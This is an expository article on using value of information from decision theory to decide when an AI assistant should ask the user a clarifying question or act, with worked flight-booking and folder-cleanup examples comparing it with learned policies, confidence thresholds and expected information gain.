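# Value of information as a rule for when an AI assistant should ask

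## The choice between asking and acting, and two ways to make it

An AI assistant built on a language model can book travel, buy goods and change files for a user, but requests for such work usually leave something out. The assistant must then either ask the user or act on a guess. One way to choose is based on value of information, a concept from decision theory. The assistant estimates how much an answer would improve the outcome, and asks only when that improvement outweighs the trouble the question causes. The main alternative is to train the model to ask at good moments without making such an estimate.

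The request "Book me a flight to London on Friday" leaves open the departure time, the price limit, the airport, whether a stop on the way is acceptable and whether the ticket must be refundable. Suppose the assistant buys the cheapest ticket, a non-refundable evening flight, and the user has an appointment in London at two in the afternoon. The user loses the fare and has to buy a more expensive ticket at short notice. Suppose instead that the assistant asks about everything, down to the seat and the meal. The ticket is right, but the user has answered eight questions for a booking that takes five minutes by hand. Some of the answers also could not have affected the booking. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two remaining flights on the same airline, where knowing the user's arrival deadline can help the assistant choose but knowing their airline preference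 cannot.

A wrong guess can do more harm than a lost fare. OpenAI's document on how its models should behave (2025) gives the example of a user who wants help to "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. But Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* warns that an agent (an assistant that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps) loses most of its usefulness if it stops at every possible question. Agents in daily use already face this choice. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code stops to ask during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

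### The parts of the decision

The *intent* is what the user wants, including preferences ("no stops") and circumstances ("I have to be there by two"). The request reveals only part of it, so the assistant can at best hold a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible intents, such as a 40 per cent chance that the user has an afternoon appointment and a 60 per cent chance that the day is free. The *actions* are the ways the assistant could finish the task, here the tickets it could buy. A *utility* is a number for how good an action is, given the intent. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses these elements to set up the problem, and most work on the problem uses similar ones.

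Suppose only two flights are left, a morning one at twice the price of the evening one, with these utilities on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Intent | Probability | Morning flight | Evening flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon appointment | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| Free day, wants a low fare | 60% | 7 | 10 |

If the assistant had to act at once, it would compare the flights' average scores, weighted by how likely it believes each intent to be. The morning flight scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2 and the evening flight scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. So it should book the morning flight, even though the user more likely wants a free day. This is because of the *stakes*, the difference in outcome between the right action and a wrong one. Wrongly booking the evening flight loses ten points, while wrongly booking the morning flight loses only three.

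In experiments, the researchers supply these numbers. Dong and colleagues give 1 point for guessing an animal correctly and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis, so that the same kind of question-and-answer game carries different stakes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes the situation as a cooperative game in which user and assistant share one reward, but only the user knows the intent it depends on. This reward can also vary by degrees, so an assistant can do well without identifying the exact intent, as in the morning flight example above.

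The *cost of asking* is the time, effort and annoyance a question causes, and it must be measured on the same scale as the utility so that the two can be compared. How to measure it is far from settled. Dong and colleagues give every question the same fixed cost and admit that this simplifies a hard problem. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, separate the interruption (the notification on the user's screen), the work of answering and the delay while the task waits. This distinction matters when an agent can withdraw a question after finding the answer itself, because the user has then been interrupted but no longer has to answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set the cost. In one of their experiments, a message has no cost up to a word limit, after which its cost rises with its length.

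Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, object to simply counting questions because that treats a necessary question and a pointless one alike. They give every question a penalty of one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, for instance because the user had already given the answer. They convert these units into utility by multiplying them by a weight, which is how much task success the user would give up to avoid one unit. That weight differs from person to person, and the assistant does not know it in advance. It is debatable whether avoidability belongs in the penalty, since a calculation of value of information already gives a pointless question no credit for its answer. But people seem likely to resent a needless question more than a useful one of the same length, and a fixed penalty per question misses that.

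The assistant may also have to choose between asking and acting more than once. Dong and colleagues call this "clarify-or-commit". At each turn, the assistant either asks a question and updates its belief from the answer, or takes its final action. The user receives the utility of that action minus a penalty for each question asked. The answer to a question about the arrival time may settle the matter, or it may show that the airport matters too. In that case, the assistant chooses again with its updated belief, and the penalty for the first question still counts.

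Real assistants have more options than these two. They can look the answer up, since the appointment may be in the user's calendar. Wang, Liu and Wang treat this search as an action that uses resources and can fail. Anthropic separates what an assistant can look up from questions of preference or intent, which only the user can settle. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) adds a fourth option, handing the matter over to a human. An assistant can also act and wait for a correction. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day, booking the morning flight and showing it to the user may be less trouble for everyone than asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this option in their game by letting the user accept or correct the assistant's action. A milder version is to state the assumption and carry on ("I assumed you need to arrive before noon"). *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies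 agents that write research reports and sorts their reactions to a vague request into asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing the gap. In the last case the assistant hasn't made a choice, and a rule for choosing can't help until something makes it notice that the request is incomplete.

### An explicit rule or a learned policy

An *explicit rule* is a written procedure that uses a belief, a utility and a cost to determine whether to ask. It runs at the moment of use and sits outside the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a neural network's output. The idea predates language models. In 1999 Eric Horvitz proposed, as a principle for software that shares the initiative with its user, that a program should reason about its uncertainty over the user's goals and start a dialogue when the benefit justifies the cost. In today's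 versions, the language model supplies the inputs. In the method of Dong and colleagues, the model outputs a probability for each intent and predicts how a user with that intent would reply, and ordinary arithmetic then determines whether to ask. Only this last step is explicit, since the inputs come from the same opaque network as everything else the assistant does.

A *learned asking policy* is a tendency to ask or to act that training has put into the model's weights. The assistant reads the conversation and produces either a question or an action, much as it produces any other text, without needing to write down any belief or cost. Two kinds of training can produce such a policy. *Fine-tuning* takes a model that has already learned language in general and trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations with well-placed questions. *Reinforcement learning* lets the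 model try out whole conversations, scores how each one ended, and adjusts the weights to make the behaviour that led to high scores more likely.

Reinforcement learning needs far more trial conversations than people could sit through, so researchers use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) start from a full description of an image, remove some of its details and have a model rewrite the rest as a natural request. The simulator keeps the full description and is instructed to answer only what the assistant asks. Since the researchers know which details are missing, they can score the assistant by the share it recovers. In the flight example, the simulator would know about the two o'clock appointment but would mention it only if the assistant asked about times.

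The simulator in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also has access to the hidden intent, and *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) observes that the same is true in the usual tests for agents with tools. This is convenient but somewhat unrealistic, because a real traveller may not have thought about the airport, may answer half the question, or may give up after two questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which looks at programming tasks, notes that a question is only worth asking if the user can answer it. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make simulators more lifelike by training them to write replies that a judging model cannot distinguish from the real person's.

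Explicit rules also depend on simulated users. Researchers mostly test the rules on them, and the calculation itself includes a small model of the user, because the assistant must predict possible answers before it can estimate what they would be worth. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately make the assistant's user model different from the simulator used in the test. If they were the same, the assistant would be predicting answers with a perfect copy of the user.

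The two approaches can overlap. Huang and colleagues train a separate small model to predict the gain from asking a given question over letting the assistant continue alone, and their system asks when the predicted gain is above zero. This threshold is an explicit rule, but the predicted gain comes from training and isn't calculated from a stated belief.

### Simpler rules

Either approach justifies its complexity only if it does better than much simpler methods. The simplest is never to ask. Much of the research on agents takes this approach, since many standard tests assume a complete request, and it is a sound choice when questions are a heavy burden or mistakes do little harm. The assistant could also ask a fixed number of questions every time. That guarantees some information, but the assistant then asks as many questions about "the 9.40 on Friday, any seat" as about "London on Friday".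 Zhang and colleagues use a more flexible version, an *interruption budget*, which caps the number of questions but lets the assistant ask fewer. Identity checks and other exchanges that the service requires do not count toward the cap.

Developers can also instruct the model to ask when it is unsure. OpenAI's document does roughly this when it tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask "as appropriate". This instruction is easy to write, but it leaves the meaning of "appropriate" to the model, so nobody can say beforehand how much doubt will trigger a question.

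Under a *confidence threshold*, the assistant keeps asking until its confidence passes a fixed level, say 90 per cent. Dong and colleagues use the confidence that the model states in words. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also test a version that asks until uncertainty about the intent has fallen by a set proportion. This is the strongest of the simple rules because it responds to how vague the request is, but it ignores the stakes and the burden of asking. If the assistant were 60 per cent confident that the day was free, it would ask the same question whether the ticket was non-refundable or free to cancel. A developer can compensate by choosing a different threshold for each task and each level of burden, and a well-chosen threshold may then do as well as a full calculation. Experiments should therefore compare the full calculation with the best threshold somebody could have found, and report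 how much work it took to find it.

### Efficiency, transparency and robustness

People who favor explicit uncertainty usually argue that it makes an assistant more efficient, transparent and robust. These terms are so loose that almost any method could meet them, so each claim needs to be specific enough that it could turn out to be false.

*Efficiency* here means the quality of the outcome for a given amount of user effort and computation. A fair test compares assistants at the same number of questions or the same burden on the user, because any assistant can improve the outcome by asking more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question or correction from the correctness score and vary the penalty, which shows how heavily the user's time must be weighted before one method overtakes another. A sharper test is possible where the value of each fact is known. *Ask2Decide*,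 a benchmark introduced in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), poses decisions that a mathematical solver can work out exactly. The solver can therefore determine how much each missing fact could change the best decision, and no human has to judge whether a question was worthwhile. Computation matters too, since an explicit rule may call the language model dozens of times before asking a single question, while a learned policy does most of its computation during training. If a learned policy reached equal outcomes with equally few questions and less computation, the claim that the explicit rule is more efficient would fail.

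*Transparency* means that a person can read the grounds of the decision, check them and change them. A log with a belief, a utility and a cost is easy to read, but readability is the weakest part of the standard, because a model can also produce a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its behaviour. A person checking the decision should be able to recompute it from the logged numbers and get the same result. The probabilities should also have good *calibration*: among the cases where the assistant put the chance of an appointment at 40 per cent, about 40 per cent of the users should have had one. If a user changes the grounds by doubling the stated cost of a question, the assistant should ask less, or at least no more, which one can test by running the same requests at both settings and counting the questions. A learned policy could in principle also pass this last test if its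 training included users with different costs.

*Robustness* means that the assistant keeps most of its performance when conditions differ from those its designers had in mind. The assistant's belief may be badly wrong, as when it is nearly certain that the user has a free day but the user has a wedding to attend. The user may be unlike the simulated ones. Or the task may be new, so that an assistant that learned to ask about flights now has to ask about a lease. Experimenters can test these cases by giving the assistant a distorted belief, substituting an inattentive simulator or a real person, or choosing a task that played no part in training or tuning. The relevant measure is how far the outcome score, minus a penalty for asking, drops between the familiar condition and the unfamiliar one. The score in the familiar condition matters too, because an assistant that never asks will lose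 little when users are inattentive but may perform poorly in both conditions.

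## The value of an answer and the rule built on it

The calculation behind the explicit rule comes from business statistics, where people wanted to know how much to spend on a survey or a test before making a decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out the mathematics for a person who has to choose under uncertainty but can pay for an experiment first. They divided the problem into *terminal analysis*, which finds the best action once a result has come in, and *preposterior analysis*, which is done before the experiment. In preposterior analysis, the decision maker works out the best action for each possible result and averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each result is. A question to a user is an experiment of this kind, and the possible answers are its results.

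Five years later the engineer Ronald Howard calculated the value of single pieces of information in a short article, *Information Value Theory*, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost it or how low its competitors will bid. It believes that its cost lies between 0 and 1 and the lowest competing bid between 0 and 2, with every value in each range equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one of the unknown numbers. Knowing its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by 1/96, while knowing the lowest competing bid would raise it by 27/96. Measured by the width of its range, the competing bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but the company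 can do much more with it. It can bid just below its competitor, or stay out if the competitor's price would not cover the expected cost.

### From belief to decision

An assistant can value a question in the same way. Let b be its belief, θ a possible intent, a an action, and U(θ, a) the utility of that action for a user with that intent. If the assistant acts now, it should take the action with the highest expected utility. The value of acting now is therefore

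V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a) ]

where the sum runs over all possible intents. Suppose the assistant first asks a question q. Each possible answer y has a probability p(y), which depends on the belief and on how users with each intent would reply. Each answer would also change the belief, and the assistant would then take the action that is best under the new belief. On average, this gives

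value after asking q = Σ p(y) × V(b after y)

The value of information is the difference between the two, and the net value of the question is what remains after its cost:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b after y) − V(b)

net value of q = VoI(q) − cost of asking

The assistant should ask the question with the highest net value if that value is above zero, and otherwise act. In the version by Dong and colleagues, the language model drafts a small set of candidate questions, and the program calculates the net value of each. The program repeats this after every answer, up to a maximum number of questions. Dong and colleagues allow only yes/no and multiple-choice questions, because the sum over answers needs a short list of them.

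A question has value only because the assistant can choose a different action after each answer. If it acts without asking, it must pick one action for all the intents it considers possible. If the same action is best after every answer, the two formulas give the same number and the question has no value, even if the answer is interesting.

Subtracting the cost also assumes that costs and benefits can be put on a common scale and added. Raiffa and Schlaifer note that this scale need not be money, and suggest the number of patients cured or the hours spent on research. For an assistant, it could be minutes of the user's time. Simple addition fails when the cost of a question depends on the outcome. For example, a user may resent a question far more if it led to a wrong booking than if it led to the right ticket. The assistant then has to use the more general form of the theory, which assigns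 a utility to each whole combination of question, answer, action and intent. It compares the questions by their expected utility, with "ask nothing" as one of the options.

### The same doubt, two verdicts

A user wants to fly to London on Friday and has either the morning or the evening flight in mind. The assistant assigns probability 0.7 to the morning flight and 0.3 to the evening flight. Booking the right flight is worth 10. If the ticket is non-refundable, the wrong flight is worth −20. If the airline exchanges tickets for a small fee, the wrong flight is still worth 8.

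| | Non-refundable ticket | Exchangeable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Right flight | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong flight | −20 | 8 |
| Acting now (book the morning flight) | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 |
| Acting after a true answer | 10 | 10 |
| Value of information | 9 | 0.6 |
| Net value if asking costs 1 | 8 | −0.4 |

The assistant should ask before buying the non-refundable ticket, but should book the exchangeable one right away. It is equally uncertain in both cases, but a mistake does more harm when the ticket is non-refundable.

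If the answer is true, the value of information is the chance of a mistake times the loss it would cause. That is 0.3 × 30 = 9 for the non-refundable ticket and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the exchangeable one. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this loss *opportunity loss*, or regret, and show that minimising its average is equivalent to maximising expected utility.

The same arithmetic gives the confidence threshold that matches the rule for each ticket. For the non-refundable ticket, a question that costs 1 is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 1/30, so the assistant should ask whenever it is less than about 97 per cent confident. For the exchangeable ticket, the chance of a mistake would have to be above one half. The chance cannot be that high with only two flights, because the assistant books the more likely one, so it would never ask.

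The value of a question also depends on what else the assistant could do. Suppose the airline lets it reserve both seats for a day, which is worth 8 whichever flight the user wants. For the non-refundable ticket, this raises the value of acting now from 1 to 8 and lowers the value of a true answer from 9 to 2. An assistant that overlooks a good cautious option will therefore ask too often.

Errors in the belief matter just as much. If the assistant were 98 per cent sure of the morning flight, the answer about the non-refundable ticket would be worth only 0.6, and it should book without asking. Raiffa and Schlaifer stress that the decision whether to gather any data always depends critically on the initial belief when a person can take only one sample or when each new sample has a substantial fixed cost. A large sample can often outweigh a poor initial belief, but only if someone decides to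 collect it, and an assistant that is wrongly sure will not ask the question that would have corrected it.

### Perfect and imperfect answers

The value of 9 assumes that the answer settles the matter. This is the value of *perfect information*, which for the whole intent is

Σ b(θ) × [ max over a of U(θ, a) ] − V(b)

Here the assistant learns the user's intent and then chooses the best action for it. Real answers usually provide *imperfect information*, because the user may tap the wrong option or misremember the appointment, or the assistant may misunderstand "not too late".

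Suppose the answer is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever flight the user wants. Out of 100 such users, 66 will say "morning", and 63 of them will want the morning flight. The other 34 will say "evening", and 27 of them will want the evening flight. The assistant's best action is still to book what the user says, so it books the right flight for 90 users and the wrong one for 10. For the non-refundable ticket, booking this way is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 on average, and the value of information falls from 9 to 6. For the exchangeable ticket, the value of information falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

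If the answers were right only 70 per cent of the time, they would be worth nothing. After hearing "evening", the assistant would consider the two flights equally likely, so it would have no reason to change its booking. Above 70 per cent, each extra percentage point of reliability adds 0.3 to the value of the question about the non-refundable ticket. If asking costs 1, the question becomes worthwhile when reliability is slightly above 73 per cent. An assistant that treats every answer as true will therefore overvalue its questions, especially when the stakes are high.

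Perfect information is still useful as an upper limit. Howard compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that no real engine can outperform. No survey or expert can be worth more than the clairvoyant's knowledge of the same facts, so a company shouldn't pay more than that for one. An assistant could use the limit to save computation. With the exchangeable ticket, knowing the intent perfectly is worth only 0.6, so if asking lowers utility by 1, no question about the choice of flight is worth asking, however well it is phrased. The assistant could work this out from the belief and the utilities alone, without drafting a question or simulating a reply.

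Information can also be perfect about one thing and imperfect about another. A user who truthfully names an airport has told the assistant exactly which airport they mean, but only part of what it needs to know about their intent. Most real questions get answers of this kind, even when the user is careful and honest.

### Why the value is never negative

Under certain conditions, the expected value of an answer can't be negative, leaving aside the downsides of asking. Intuitively, this is because the assistant could ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. If it switches only when the answer makes another action look better, it can't do worse on average.

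The formal proof starts from the fact that the expected utility of a fixed action is a probability-weighted sum of utilities, so it is a linear function of the belief. Let p be the probability that the user wants the morning flight. With a non-refundable ticket, the expected utility is 30p − 20 for booking the morning flight and 10 − 30p for booking the evening flight. Plotted against p, these are two straight lines, and V(b) is the higher of the two at each point. Its graph is V-shaped, with a minimum of −5 at p = 0.5. The maximum of linear functions is always *convex*, which means that a line segment between any two points on the graph never runs below the graph.

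The proof also relies on the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, averaging to the present one. If answers are right 90 per cent of the time, "morning" raises p from 0.7 to about 0.95 and "evening" lowers it to about 0.21. The assistant expects these answers with probabilities of 0.66 and 0.34, so the weighted average is 0.7 again. If the average were higher, the assistant would have reason to raise its belief before asking.

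These two facts give the result. For any convex function, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average, which is known as *Jensen's inequality*. Applied to V, this means that

Σ p(y) × V(b after y) ≥ V(b)

so VoI(q) is at least zero. In the flight example, the left side is 0.66 × 8.64 + 0.34 × 3.82 = 7 (with the rounding removed) and the right side is 1. The two sides are equal if one action remains best after every answer.

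The guarantee holds on average over answers. Of the 100 users above, 7 want the morning flight but give an answer that leads the assistant to book the evening one. Each of them ends up with −20, whereas booking without asking would have given them 10.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues extend Howard's argument to assistants and state the conditions of the proof. The assistant must have the same actions available before and after the question, and each action must be as good afterwards as before. This condition fails if the last morning seat sells out while the user is thinking. The assistant must also update its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, and each answer must be as likely as the assistant predicted.

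An assistant built on a language model can easily violate the condition about updating. Dong and colleagues obtain each new belief by showing the model a hypothetical question and answer and prompting it to estimate the probabilities again. These estimates need not average out to the original belief. If the model put the morning flight at 50 per cent after either answer, the calculation would value the question at −5 − 1 = −6, which is impossible for a consistent belief. Checking for a negative value of information, before any cost, could therefore be an easy way to detect that the model's probabilities are inconsistent.

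For an answer to have value, the assistant must also act on what it learns. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the expected benefit of an answer is zero if the assistant's choice of action does not depend on its belief. A language model that asks a sensible question and then gives the response it would have given anyway has wasted the user's time.

The proof also assumes that asking changes nothing except what the assistant knows. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* examines what happens when competitors react to an inquiry. Their behaviour is part of the uncertain state of the world, so that state may depend on what the decision maker does. The paper uses game theory to generalise the classical concept to such cases. This rarely matters for an assistant that only asks its own user. It matters in practice if the assistant negotiates for the user, because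 asking a seller about a discount for immediate payment reveals that the buyer is in a hurry.

Even a cooperative user does not guarantee a fixed set of actions, because language models usually make up their options as they go. After an answer, the model may draft proposals that it had not considered before, and they may be better or worse. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case. Suppose the model drafts K proposals independently after each answer and the assistant picks the best. Each draft comes within ε of the best possible action with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and no two actions differ in value by more than D. The average loss from imperfect drafting is then at most

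ε + (D − ε) × δ^K

If the answer would raise the value of the best possible action by more than the possible loss, asking is better than acting now, leaving aside the burden of the question. In the non-refundable case, D is 30. Suppose that ε is 1 and that each draft has a 20 per cent chance of not being good enough. With one draft, the possible loss is 6.8, so asking is not guaranteed to be better if the answer is worth 6. With three drafts, the possible loss falls to about 1.2, and asking is guaranteed to be better. These losses are worst-case limits, and a single draft may still do well in practice.

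### Looking only one question ahead

The formula for VoI(q) is a one-step rule because it values a question as if the assistant had to act right after the answer. This keeps the computation small, but it can miss questions that are useful only in combination.

Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the user wants the morning or the evening flight, or whether they prefer Heathrow or Gatwick. The two options are equally likely in each case, and the two preferences are independent. A fully flexible ticket is worth 6 whatever the user prefers. A cheap fixed ticket is worth 10 if it matches both preferences and 0 otherwise.

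Without any answers, a given fixed ticket has a one in four chance of matching and is worth 2.5 on average, so the assistant should buy the flexible ticket, which is worth 6. If the user names only the time of day, the best fixed ticket has an even chance of matching and is worth 5 on average. The flexible ticket is still better, so the answer doesn't change the action and its value is 0. The same is true if the assistant asks only about the airport. But if the assistant knows both details, it can buy the right fixed ticket, which is worth 10, so the two answers together are worth 4.

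At a cost of 1 per question, the assistant should ask both and finish with 10 − 2 = 8. An assistant that follows the one-step rule finds that either question alone is worth 0, less than its cost of 1, so it buys the flexible ticket and finishes with 6. If the user happened to mention the time of day, the airport question would be worth 4 and the assistant would ask it. Repeating the rule after every answer does not help, because the assistant rejects both questions at the start and never gets a first answer.

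The bidding company in the article that Howard and Matheson reprinted shows the same effect, but less strongly. Knowing both its own cost and the competing bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the 28/96 total of their separate values. With both numbers, the company can bid whenever the competitor's price exceeds its actual cost, and it never loses money.

As long as the assistant's belief is sound and its action ends the conversation, the one-step rule can lead it to stop asking too early, but not to ask when it should have acted. If a question has positive net value under the rule, asking it and acting on the answer is better than acting now, and the option to ask further questions can only add to that value. The assistant may still ask the wrong question first, because the rule ignores whether a question would make later ones useful.

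A complete solution would plan the whole conversation, including every possible question, answer and follow-up. The number of paths grows very quickly. With five candidate questions and three possible answers to each, looking one question ahead means evaluating 15 new beliefs, and looking two ahead means evaluating 225 at the end of the second round. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider exact planning infeasible for conversations in natural language, so they use the one-step rule, which they acknowledge is short-sighted. They leave efficient multi-step estimates to future work.

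A simpler remedy for the flight example is to let the assistant consider several questions as a package. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's theory, a decision maker can value an experiment made up of many observations as a whole. If the assistant added "Morning or evening, and Heathrow or Gatwick?" as a candidate, that message would have a value of 4, and the assistant would choose it under the one-step rule even at a cost of 2. This handles the simple case in which two or three known gaps all have to be filled before any answer is useful, but it does not solve the general problem, because the right follow-up often depends on the previous answer.

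### When the user can correct a mistake

We have assumed so far that the conversation ends when the assistant acts. If the user can look at the result and object, acting also gives the assistant information, so it has to compare asking now with possibly being corrected later. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build this comparison into REVOIR, their procedure for deciding between asking and acting.

Let R(b) be the expected reward of the best action under belief b, minus any cost of the action itself. REVOIR then calculates

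value of acting = R(b) + average over the user's reactions of [ R(b after correction) − cost of the correction ]

If the user accepts the result, the conversation ends and the part in brackets is zero. If the user objects, the assistant updates its belief and acts again. The value of a question builds on this:

value of asking = average over answers of [ value of acting after the answer ] − cost of the question and the answer

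The assistant asks only if the value of asking is higher than the value of acting now. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the whole value of acting after an answer, not for the improvement over acting now. By their usage, a true answer about the non-refundable ticket would have a value of 10 instead of 9. The decision is the same because they compare this number with the value of acting now instead of with zero.

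Suppose the assistant's first attempt is right 70 per cent of the time. A right result is worth 10 and a rejected one is worth 0. A question costs 1 and a correction costs 2, and either one tells the assistant everything it needs to know. If the user can make corrections, acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 9.4

while asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should act. If the action is final, acting is worth only 0.7 × 10 = 7 and asking is still worth 9, so the assistant should ask. A correction is twice as much trouble as a question, but the user has to make one only 30 per cent of the time. The expected cost of corrections is therefore 0.6, which is less than the certain cost of 1 for the question. In this example, asking first would become the better choice only if a correction cost more than about 3.3.

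This result assumes that the user will notice a wrong booking and that it does no harm before the user fixes it. If each wrong booking also led to a cancellation fee worth 5, acting at once would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 2 − 5) = 7.9, less than the 9 from asking, so the assistant should ask. If users caught only half of the wrong bookings, acting would be worth 8.2, also less than 9. Acting is the better choice only if they catch more than five out of six. That seems plausible for a flight at the wrong time of day, which the user will see in the confirmation. It is much less plausible for a wrong figure deep inside a spreadsheet, so an assistant shouldn't count on corrections in that kind of work.

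REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction, because simulating whether each possible user would object would take too many calls to the language model. In their question-answering experiments, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set this chance to 1 minus the probability of the most likely intent. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 this gives 0.3, which matches the example above. But the estimate doesn't depend on what the assistant proposes. Suppose there are four equally likely intents and one answer that would score 0.8 out of 1 with all of them, enough for every user to accept it. The formula would still give a 75 per cent chance of a correction. If corrected answers scored 1 and corrections carried no penalty, the estimated value of acting would be 0.8 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.55, more than the maximum possible score. A question that revealed the intent, with a penalty of 0.05, would be worth 0.95. That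 is more than the true value of acting, 0.8, but the assistant would not ask it. The shortcut is most accurate when an answer suits one intent and fails for all the others, and it can make the assistant too willing to act when one answer partly satisfies everyone.

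## Why reducing uncertainty is not the same as improving the decision

An assistant needs a utility for every combination of intent and action before it can calculate the value of information. Many methods for choosing questions don't use utilities. They pick the question whose answer should most reduce the assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants. This often produces sensible questions, but it can also lead an assistant to ask about a trivial detail and guess about a serious one.

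### Entropy and expected information gain

The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. For a belief b it is

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) × log₂ b(θ)

and its unit is the bit. An assistant that is certain of the intent has an entropy of 0. Two equally likely intents give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. Uneven beliefs have lower entropy, so a 70/30 belief about the morning and evening flights has 0.881 bits.

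Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's work to measure how much an experiment can teach the person who runs it. For a question to a user, the *expected information gain* (EIG) is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ p(y) × H(b after y)

If the user's answers about the flight are right 90 per cent of the time, hearing "morning" would cut the entropy from 0.881 bits to 0.27, and hearing "evening" would cut it to 0.73. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.425 bits, so the EIG is 0.881 − 0.425 = 0.456 bits.

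The same number comes out if the assistant looks at the answers instead of the intents:

EIG(q) = H(answers) − Σ b(θ) × H(answers from a user with intent θ)

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the assistant already knew the intent. In the flight example, the difference is again 0.925 − 0.469 = 0.456 bits.

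The second form makes it easy to spot questions whose answers reveal nothing about what the user wants. Suppose the assistant asks "Aisle or window?" to find out which flight the user wants, and half the users with each intent say "window". The answer is completely unpredictable, with 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the flight would not make it more predictable, so the EIG is 1 − 1 = 0. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of guessing a famous person, where the answer to a question about thrash metal and death metal is hard to predict even for someone who knows who the person is. A system that always chose the question with the least predictable answer would ask the user questions of this kind and learn little from them.

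Choosing the question with the highest EIG is the usual form of *Bayesian experimental design*, a framework for planning experiments from an explicit belief. The experimenter picks the most informative experiment, runs it, updates the belief and picks again. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes EIG as the most common objective and typically the best-performing one, but the framework doesn't require it. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) writes every criterion for choosing an experiment as an expected utility, and the value of information also fits that description. So people can agree on how to represent beliefs, predict answers and make updates while disagreeing about whether to maximise EIG.

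EIG depends only on the belief and the predicted answers. A true answer about the flight therefore gains 0.881 bits whichever ticket is involved, although its value of information is 9 for a non-refundable ticket and 0.6 for an exchangeable one. If the user's answers are right only 70 per cent of the time, the value of information is zero, but the EIG is still 0.10 bits. This is because an answer that only moves the belief along one of the straight lines in the graph of V(b) has no value, while the entropy curve bends everywhere, so every answer that could shift the belief adds to the EIG.

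### Cleaning up a folder

A user tells an assistant to clean up a folder, and the assistant is unsure about two unrelated details. The first is what to name an archive. The user is equally likely to prefer either of two names, and the wrong one means a loss of 0.1. The second is whether to delete an old subfolder, which the user still needs with a probability of 5 per cent. Deleting it wrongly means a loss of 100, and keeping it needlessly means a loss of 1.

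| | Archive name | Old subfolder |
|---|---|---|
| Best action without asking | Pick either name | Keep it |
| Expected loss without asking | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Expected loss after a true answer | 0 | 0 |
| EIG | 1 bit | 0.286 bits |
| Value of information | 0.05 | 0.95 |

An assistant that ranks questions by expected information gain (EIG) would ask about the name first, even though the question about the subfolder has 19 times the value of information. If the user will answer only one question, the expected loss is 0.95 after asking about the name and 0.05 after asking about the subfolder.

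Asking about the subfolder has a value of less than 1, even though wrongly deleting it would lose 100. Deleting without asking would lose 5 on average, so a sensible assistant that couldn't ask would keep the subfolder. Asking is valuable mainly because the answer will probably let the assistant delete the subfolder safely.

More uncertainty can make a question less valuable. If the chance that the user needs the subfolder rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, the EIG of asking rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, but the value of information falls from 0.99 to 0.5. At 50 per cent, the assistant would keep the subfolder without asking, and half the time that would be what the user wanted.

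Rainforth and colleagues note that an experimenter can define EIG for almost any quantity, so a developer could improve it by measuring uncertainty about the right action instead of uncertainty about everything the user wants. This removes questions that can't affect the action, but it doesn't help with the folder. The right action includes both the folder's name and the treatment of the subfolder, and asking about the name still yields more bits.

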